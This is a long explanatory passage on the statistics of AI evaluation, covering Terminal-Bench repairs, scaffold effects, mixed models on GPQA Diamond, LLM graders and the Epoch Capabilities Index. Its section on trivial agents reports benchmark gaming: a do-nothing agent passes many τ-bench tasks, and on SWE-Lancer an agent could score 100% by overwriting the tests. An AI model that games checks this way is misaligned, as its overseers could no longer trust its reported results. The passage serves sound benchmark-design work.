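Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May. The success rate on one task, asking for a program that works in two programming languages, rose from 5% to 80% after its tests were repaired. Other repairs lowered scores. A typesetting task had been accepting wrong answers because its tests had no correct answer to compare them with, and its success rate fell from 53% to 37%. The repairs raised the total score by about 4 points on average across all the agents, and most of the gain came from five tasks.

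Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a pairing of a model with a scaffold, on both versions. The largest gain was 12 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The ranking hardly changed. No agent moved by more than three places, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979).

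A fault can change scores without changing ranks because it often affects every agent. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so ten impossible tasks would lower a perfect agent's score by 11 points, and no other agent could pass them either. In the Rasch model, a fault that blocks correct solutions acts like extra difficulty. Suppose a repair lowers a task's difficulty from 6 to 1. An agent with an ability of 1 then goes from a 0.7% chance of success to 50%, and an agent with an ability of 2 goes from 1.8% to 73%. The gap widens, but the stronger agent stays ahead.

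The audit's results partly fit this pattern. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain from the repairs. The scores of the two weakest agents, which had been below 40%, fell slightly.

Ranks can change when a fault affects some agents more than others. The Chinese company Z.ai had earlier found that Claude Code crashed in some containers because they lacked a standard set of system tools. Z.ai reported that fixing the containers, without changing any instructions, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An agent whose scaffold did not need those tools would have gained nothing from the fix.

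The correlation of 0.958 is also weak evidence that the two versions rank similar agents in the same order. The versions share 61 unchanged tasks, which make the rankings more alike, and the 19 agents range from weak to strong, so the correlation can be high even if agents with similar scores change places. Buyers usually compare agents with similar scores, and a move of three places could change their decision.

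### Model, scaffold or pair

On version 3.0, a harder set of 74 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Fable 5 followed with 33.8% in Claude Code. These scores compare two products, each a model combined with a scaffold, so they don't show which model would do better in the same scaffold.

To find out, an evaluator has to run every model in every scaffold. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) did this with two models and three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark from Alibaba. The table shows the success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

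| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% (34 to 62) | 38% (24 to 52) |
| OpenCode | 50% (36 to 64) | 46% (32 to 60) |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% (36 to 64) | 46% (32 to 60) |

In a task-by-task comparison, Goose scored 8 points below OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5 (interval from 18 below to level) and 2 points below it with Qwen 3.6 Plus (interval from 12 below to 8 above). OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK tied with each other on both models. Changing the model shifted the score by 10 points in Goose and by 4 in the other scaffolds.

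Fifty tasks are too few to separate these effects from chance. Vats and Golev ran each pair only once, so the gaps include run-to-run variation. Their paper also gives two counts of the tasks each pair solved, and these differ by up to two tasks, or 4 percentage points.

The difference in token use was much clearer. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This gap was almost the same with both models, so it comes mainly from the scaffolds, though some of it may be due to differences in how they report tokens.

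Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold had a detectable lead. In a small check on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, one model, run once in each scaffold, solved 19, 20 and 20 tasks.

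Some pairs of model and scaffold did behave differently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on a set of 445 easier tasks. The length limit on responses may explain the gap. When the model exceeded the limit, Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be due to chance. If the explanation is right, the loss comes from the combination of model and scaffold, because the model did better in other scaffolds and OpenCode did well with other models.

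When both ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, on the 45 hardest tasks (90% interval 7 to 23). On the 445 easier tasks, its lead was less than 2 points. A scaffold's advantage can therefore depend on the tasks as well as on the model it runs.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found much larger gaps between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. But more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap for GPT-5.4 disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Codex's advantage was mostly speed, so all of it matters to a customer who needs the work done quickly, but a researcher who wants to know which tasks the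 model can solve should extend the time limit first.

An advantage that persists across scaffolds comes from the model, one that persists across models comes from the scaffold, and one that appears in only one combination comes from the pairing. When each developer tests its own model only in its own scaffold, nobody can tell which of these explains a higher score, so the score should be reported with the names of both the model and the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists results by combination on its *Terminal Bench* page for this reason.

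### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, released in August 2026, addressed both the resource limits and the faulty tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. A fast scaffold therefore has less of an advantage than before, although the longer runs can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the new version, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

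The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Two of the eight had become too easy, because all the latest models they considered solved them in five out of five attempts. Two had prompted models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Removing easy tasks lowers scores even if the models stay the same. An agent that solved 25 of 74 tasks scored 33.8%. Without two of the tasks it solved, it would have scored 23 of 72, or 31.9%. A fall of about 2 points between versions of the benchmark could therefore come entirely from the change in tasks.

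Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show which results remain valid. A change in the first number, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means that agents have to run the tasks again because the tasks or their resources have changed. A change in the second number means that the old attempts only need to be regraded, and a change in the third means that the old results still stand. Readers can therefore see when two scores aren't directly comparable, but the numbering doesn't put scores from different versions on a common scale.

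### An agent that does nothing

Another weakness of tests that check only a system's final state is that the correct final state is sometimes the same as the starting one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database, subject to the company's rules. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies.

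Some requests are deliberately impossible to grant, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rules and refuses, which should leave the database unchanged. Many of these tasks don't require any particular text in the reply, so an agent that never replies to the customer also passes them.

Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent gets the same result on every run, so its pass^5 on the airline tasks is also 38%. A real agent's pass^5 is usually lower than its pass@1, so the stricter test of reliability makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

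These pass rates are floors, like the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option test or the accuracy of a market price in forecasting. Readers need them to interpret the scores, because 44% is 38 points above the floor on the retail tasks but only 6 points above it on the airline tasks.

Subtracting the floor doesn't fully correct the score, because a real agent can fail tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Suppose an agent scores 50% on the airline tasks, 38% of which require no action. If it passed all of those, it solved only 19% of the remaining tasks. If it failed half of them by granting impossible requests, it must have solved 50% of the remaining tasks. The same score could therefore come from a cautious agent that isn't very capable or a more capable one that gives refunds it should refuse. Benchmark results should include the floor and a separate score for each group of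 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting results from trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Another trivial agent, which replied to every customer with the entire contents of the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks because some tests only checked whether the reply contained particular text. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests. Running such agents before release takes little work and can reveal faults that would otherwise inflate later scores.

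## GPQA Diamond: separating question difficulty from ability

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote the questions, and the set includes only those that other specialists answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong. A model can answer them without tools or a scaffold, so the score avoids most of the complications of agent benchmarks. The score still depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions.

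Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report that the US standards agency NIST published as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. They analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test of general knowledge in several languages).

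### These questions or questions like them

Suppose model E always solves the same 160 of the 198 questions, and model F always solves the same 152. Their benchmark accuracies are 80.8% and 76.8%. Neither score involves luck, so E is certainly better on these questions.

Now suppose the two models' results differ on 40 questions, of which E solved 24 and F solved the other 16. A new set of 198 similar questions would contain a different mix of those that suit E and those that suit F. As in the task-by-task comparison of coding agents, the standard error of E's lead is about √40, or 6.3 questions. E's lead of eight is only 1.3 standard errors, so E might well lose on the new set.

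Real models also vary between runs. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give the variance of a score from n questions with k runs each:

variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here μ is the model's average chance of success, and σ² is the variance of that chance from question to question. The first term is run-to-run variation, and the second comes from the choice of questions. Only the first affects benchmark accuracy, while both affect generalized accuracy. With μ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.12, the 95% intervals on 198 questions would be:

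| Quantity | 1 run per question | 8 runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.8 points | ±1.0 point |
| Generalized accuracy | ±5.6 points | ±4.9 points |

The usual standard error formula gives ±5.6 points for a single run, which is correct for generalized accuracy but twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows the same pattern in the actual results on GPQA Diamond. According to the report, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

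Saying that a model is good at graduate-level science is a claim about generalized accuracy. The wider population of questions is hypothetical. It consists of the questions that similar writers would have produced and similar screening would have kept, so there is no list of them from which the 198 questions could have been randomly drawn. An evaluator can also define the population more broadly. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) treats the subject areas of a test as a sample too, so that its conclusions extend to new subjects, and finds that the ranking of models changes from one subject to another.

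None of these intervals allows for leaked questions. If the published questions were in a model's training data, the model will probably do worse on new ones, so the interval around its score will probably be too high.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version has two lines:

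log odds of success = ability − difficulty

difficulty ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The first line is the Rasch formula in another form. In the second, the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, which the evaluator estimates from the data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that a Rasch model whose abilities and difficulties both come from such distributions is exactly a GLMM.

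A mixed statistical model has both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a quantity the evaluator estimates for its own sake, such as the ability of one named AI model. A random effect is one draw from a population, and the evaluator also estimates how much that population varies. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), the six versions of Google's Gemini are fixed and the 428 test questions are random. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), models answer a set list of yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The questions are fixed and the papers are random, because the conclusions should extend to other papers but not to other questions.

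Treating difficulty as random also helps to estimate it. Suppose that 22 models, each with an ability of 1, all fail a question. Based on their answers alone, the best estimate of its difficulty would be infinite. But if τ is 2, very hard questions are rare, and the most probable difficulty is about 4.0, which gives each model a 5% chance of success. If only three models had tried the question and failed, the most probable difficulty would be 2.4 and the chance of success 20%. This pull toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, is stronger when there is less evidence about a question.

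The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole bell curve of question difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of average difficulty, but with τ = 2 it averages about 65% over the population of questions. The average is lower because, when a model is likely to succeed, an easier question raises its chance by less than an equally harder question lowers it.

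On GPQA Diamond, NIST found that simple averages and the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The intervals were narrowest with the GLMM, wider when averaging several runs per question without a GLMM, and widest with the simple average. The GLMM gains precision by assuming more. The version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, that questions are independent, and that the same questions are hard for every model. It also doesn't account for the fact that random guessing would get about a quarter of GPQA's four-option questions right.

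Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST recommends the method only where the GLMM is well specified. Researchers can check whether the intervals contain the true generalized accuracy only in a simulation, where they know its value. A narrow interval on a real benchmark therefore doesn't prove that it contains the true value.

The assumption that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model is the most doubtful one for AI models, because they are trained differently. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes it by giving each model and each question a position in a shared space. The further a question is from a model, the less likely the model is to answer it correctly, whatever its overall ability. In the example of E and F, these distances could explain the 16 questions that only the weaker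 model solved.

### A disputed drop in maths scores

Treating questions as random can change a study's conclusion. GSM-Symbolic took 100 school maths problems, made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. The models consistently did worse on the variants, and the paper concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and fitted a GLMM to each:

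log odds of success = baseline + b × variant + effect of the problem

"Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so the fixed effect b measures the drop. Each original shares a random problem effect with its 50 variants, so the 5,000 variants don't count as 5,000 independent questions. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance for half of those eight.

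Since 1973, psychologists have called the underlying mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher commits it by testing a few words or sentences and drawing conclusions about language in general. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a drop of a few points, so the 12 non-significant results do not show that those models reason equally well on both sets.

### Which questions are hard for models

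GPQA labels each question's difficulty, for example as hard for an undergraduate, hard for a graduate student or suited to an expert. NIST compared these labels with the difficulties that the GLMM had estimated from the 22 models' answers. The labels barely predicted the estimates, and the median estimated difficulty was about the same in all three groups, although the undergraduate-level questions varied the most. Subject was a better predictor, as chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

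NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The screening could also have weakened the relationship, because an undergraduate-level question entered the Diamond set only if most outsiders had failed it, which would have excluded many of the easy ones.

A question can also look hard because its answer key is wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model 50 times on each question in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. They picked out 18 questions that the model got right at most 10% of the time but kept answering in much the same way. Eight of the 18 were mislabelled or ambiguous. A model that finds a problem hard tends to make different mistakes on different attempts, so a consistent "wrong" answer is a reason to check the key.

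### Two tasks with the same average

BIG-Bench Hard includes "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. A group of the tested models averaged about 83% on both. By the GLMM's estimates, results varied more from question to question on Penguins, while answers to the same question varied more on Formal Fallacies.

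For a model with an average score of μ, these two kinds of variation add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.141 at 83%, so the larger one is, the smaller the other must be.

This affects whether asking a model the same question again helps. Suppose a model had an 83% chance of answering each Formal Fallacies question correctly. Taking the majority of five answers would raise its score to 96%. If it always solved the same 83% of the Penguins questions, the majority vote would change nothing. The real tasks lie between these extremes, but repeated attempts should help more on Formal Fallacies. To get a more precise score on Penguins, an evaluator would do better to add questions than runs.

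### When a model marks the answers

A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but another language model often grades open-ended ones, so scores can also vary with the choice of grader. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, divides the variance in scores among any number of such sources. Researchers can then predict how precise scores would be under a different design, such as one with more questions or more graders.

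Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to about 350,000 grades. In the main comparison, nine graders each marked 42 systems three times on a scale from 0 to 5. A system here is a model with a particular prompt. When the same graders mark every system on the same questions, the error variance relevant to comparing systems is

error variance = V(sq)/q + V(sg)/g + V(sqg)/(qg) + V(e)/(qgr)

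where q is the number of questions, g the number of graders and r the number of times each grader marks an answer. V(sq) measures how far systems differ in which questions suit them, and V(sg) how far graders differ in which systems they favour. V(sqg) covers preferences that appear only on particular questions, and V(e) is the change when a grader marks the same answer again. A grader's general strictness doesn't appear, because it lowers every system's score equally.

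Adding questions shrinks every term except V(sg)/g. For example, a grader that gives higher marks to long answers will favour a wordy system however many questions there are. The table shows how large a difference between two systems must be to be significant on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation prompts. Anand reports the first two figures, and the other two follow from the variance components.

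| Questions | Graders | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 points |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 points |
| 30 | 2 | 0.49 points |

Adding a second grader helps almost as much as adding an unlimited number of questions. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. After conversion to the same scale, their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were too small for one grader to detect reliably.

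How much graders disagree depends on which graders a study includes and on their task. In this theory, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one grader and unlimited questions, reliability on MT-Bench could reach at most 0.60 when the study included all nine graders, among them a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and at most 0.80 when it included only the six current graders.

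When graders instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.99, but this result comes from only 11 systems. The method introduced another bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators using such comparisons should show each pair in both orders.

The same arithmetic applies to scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted a generalized linear mixed model to each of nine agent benchmarks, with random effects for tasks, models, scaffolds and their pairings. Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Rankings of model-and-scaffold pairs had a reliability of at least 0.94, but for rankings of models alone it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because extra tasks don't show how the models would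 perform in other scaffolds.

### Another grader or the same one again

Two studies seem to disagree about how much graders affect scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found that when one grader marked one answer per question, differences between graders made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's MT-Bench score. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) found that grading hardly affected scores on a Microsoft test of how well AI products understand office documents. When a panel of three graders marked the same answers three times, the standard deviation of the score was 0.15 to 0.18 points out of 100. New answers from the same product moved the score by 0.25 to 0.45 points.

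The Microsoft researchers repeated the grading with the same three graders, so they measured V(e) but not the differences between graders. Repeating the grading doesn't show whether a grader is stricter than others, because a strict grader is strict every time. In a separate check, any two of the three graders agreed with the full panel on only 78 to 89% of the claims they marked, so a different panel could have produced a different score. Anand's panel included the same grader twice, through two different providers. The disagreement between the two copies was only 1.4 to 5.0% of the disagreement between distinct current graders.

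The 94% also depends on the design, which uses 80 questions but only one grader. For answers from GPT-5.2, questions contributed more variance to an individual grade than graders did (0.63 against 0.34). Averaging over 80 questions cuts the question variance to 0.008, while the grader variance stays at 0.34. Much of the grader variance comes from differences in how strict graders are overall. These differences matter when comparing a score with a fixed threshold or with a score from another grader, but not when one grader marks every model.

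Graders' biases toward particular models still distort rankings. Three different models came first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five graders marked the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it graded the answers itself, but came last on average across all five graders.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend rotating the graders so that each marks an equal share of the answers. This requires no more grading than using one grader, and the differences in strictness cancel out. The researchers compared several methods with five grades per question, treating the full panel's ranking as correct. The wrong winner was picked 51% of the time with one grader, 27% with all five marking every answer, and 20% with rotation. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five graders share, such as a preference for long answers, because the panel's own ranking contains it too.

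Evaluators can also underestimate V(e) by accident. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the graders stored their replies and at first returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated gradings. If Anand had not noticed this, the graders would have appeared perfectly consistent.

### Fewer than twenty results

Agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each, so evaluators often have only a few results. If an agent solves a task in all five attempts, the standard error formula gives √(1 × 0/5), or zero, which would mean that the agent can never fail.

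Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each success rate is before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, five successes in five attempts give an average estimate of 86%, with a 95% interval from 54% to almost 100%. If earlier evidence suggested a rate of about 40% and carried as much weight as five attempts, the same five successes would give an average estimate of 70%.

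*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this approach to results in layers, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The paper recommends it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are too few for the usual error bars. The method estimates all the layers together, so results on similar tasks help to set the prior for each task. This partial pooling works like the shrinkage of question difficulties in a GLMM. The main addition is that the evaluator states priors for quantities such as the average ability and the spread between tasks, which keeps the estimates stable when the data are sparse.

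Their example is GAIA, a test of general assistance, with about ten attempts per model and setting on each of 165 tasks. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary more from task to task, therefore fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial model, which predicts more mixed results. In the beta-binomial analysis, more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty but had no clear effect for o1 on hard tasks.

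The example has few results per task but 11,650 in total, so the estimate for each task could draw on many results from the others. An evaluator with only 15 results on a new kind of task has much less data to draw on, so the estimate depends more on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a prior at least makes its assumptions explicit, and they advise checking whether it implies plausible scores before fitting the model. An evaluator can also try several reasonable priors and report how much the estimate changes.

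One of the paper's rules treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe with so little data. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, a model that solved 5 of 10 tasks has an interval from about 23% to 77%. That contains the interval of a model that solved 600 of 1,000, from 57% to 63%. The two therefore count as equivalent, although the first model's true success rate could easily be 20 points lower.

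## The Epoch Capabilities Index: comparing models that took different tests

The statistical models fitted to GPQA Diamond's results compare AI models that all answered the same questions. AI models released several years apart can rarely be compared this way. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Developers then move on to harder benchmarks, where older models would score near zero. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

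The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates every model's ability on one scale, even when two models have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four fifths were missing.

### One curve per benchmark

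The index uses the item response formula with a discrimination parameter, but a whole benchmark takes the place of a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the index's name for a model's ability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope is steep when its questions are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then solves many more of them, and shallow when it mixes easy and hard questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

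Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index first corrects for guessing and faulty questions by rescaling each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 100%. On a four-option test, where guessing gets 25% on average, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its main problems, so a score of 40% becomes 70%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a computer to adjust the values to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates stable. The current index uses a Bayesian version, which also estimates how widely each benchmark's scores scatter around the curve, so a noisy benchmark counts for less.

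Data can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and so the expected scores too. Doubling them all while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose two values. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the current index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

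### A link through a third model

Suppose three new models, A, B and C, take two tests with a slope of 1:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken |
| B | not taken | 50% |
| C | 50% | 27% |

If we set C's capability to 0, X's difficulty is also 0, because C scored 50% on X. A's 73% on X corresponds to a gap of 1, so A's capability is 1. C's 27% on Y corresponds to a gap of −1, so Y's difficulty is 1. B scored 50% on Y, so B's capability is also 1, equal to A's even though A's percentage is 23 points higher.

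C's luck affects the comparison, as well as A's and B's. If each test has 100 questions and the models' luck is independent, the difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.43 units. It would be about 0.30 if A and B had taken the same test. With ten models in C's position, the standard error would fall to 0.32.

More linking models don't help if they all share the same weakness. C's low score on Y could mean that Y is hard or that C is bad at what Y tests. If Y tests programming and C is weak at programming, Y might be no harder than X for most models. B's capability would then be 0, one unit below A's. Both explanations fit the scores in the table, so choosing between them would require results from other models that took both tests.

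Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. New benchmarks that hardly any model can do have the same problem, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

A simple average would do worse with such an incomplete table. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in a simulation that missing scores and large differences in difficulty, when combined, distort simple averages more than their separate effects would suggest. The paper recommends publishing rankings from item response theory (IRT) alongside simple averages, but notes that the result still needs to be checked on real data.

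### Checking the index and measuring progress

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained an average of 81% of the variation in the scores. This is a modest test, because the curves were fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with an outside measure, METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks as the time people take to do them. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest.

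The index's capability scores explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models. Newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so any two measures of progress will be correlated over several years. The index's advantage over single benchmarks is therefore better evidence for it than the 85% itself. The current index includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks, so they no longer provide an outside check.

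The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain came from better methods rather than more computing power. On their central estimate, the computing power needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. Estimates from three families of Llama models ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

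Progress seemed to speed up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This increase, a factor of 1.95, was just under the factor of 2 that the researchers had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so this result alone is weak evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the change to April 2024 and notes that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

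Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In its data from September 2026, the best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among earlier models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

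### Current values and the best-setting rule

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. These are some of the values from September 2026:

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none, by definition |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

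The intervals of the last three models overlap almost completely, but this doesn't prove that they are equally capable. Each interval describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the estimated gap between those two is wrong, all scores above 150 move in the same direction. To rank two models, an evaluator needs the interval for the difference between them.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The trend for reasoning models had predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. A high index value doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects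 of its employees.

Epoch AI wants the index to show the most a model can do. When a model has results at several levels of thinking effort or from several providers, the index takes the highest score on each benchmark. Picking the highest score favors lucky results, so it tends to overstate ability. In the GPQA Diamond example, a single run had a standard error of about 1.4 points from run-to-run variation. If a model had five equally good settings and each was run once, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on that benchmark, which reduces the excess to about 0.4 points.

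For a model scoring near 50%, one index point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Luck of this size would therefore add less than one index point, though it could add more on a small test run only once per setting. If all models gained equally, the fit would mostly lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and hardly change the models' estimated capabilities. The bias mainly favours models that evaluators have tested in more settings than other models.

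Real differences between settings probably matter more than luck. A model's maths score might come from its slowest and most expensive setting and its coding score from another, so the index can describe a combination that nobody uses. Mixing settings suits a study of the limits of AI, but results for a single setting are more useful to a customer choosing a model for everyday work.

### More than one ability

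The index summarises each model in a single number, which can hide differences between kinds of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

To calculate these separate values, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model whose software value is above its general one does better on software than its other scores suggest. The method rescales every field to the general index's pace, so it can't show whether AI is improving faster in maths or in software.

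The same pattern appears across many models, whereas a reversal of a few points between two models could be noise. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also describe an analysis in which Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the combinations of scores on which models differ most. Two combinations explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths, as Claude models often were.

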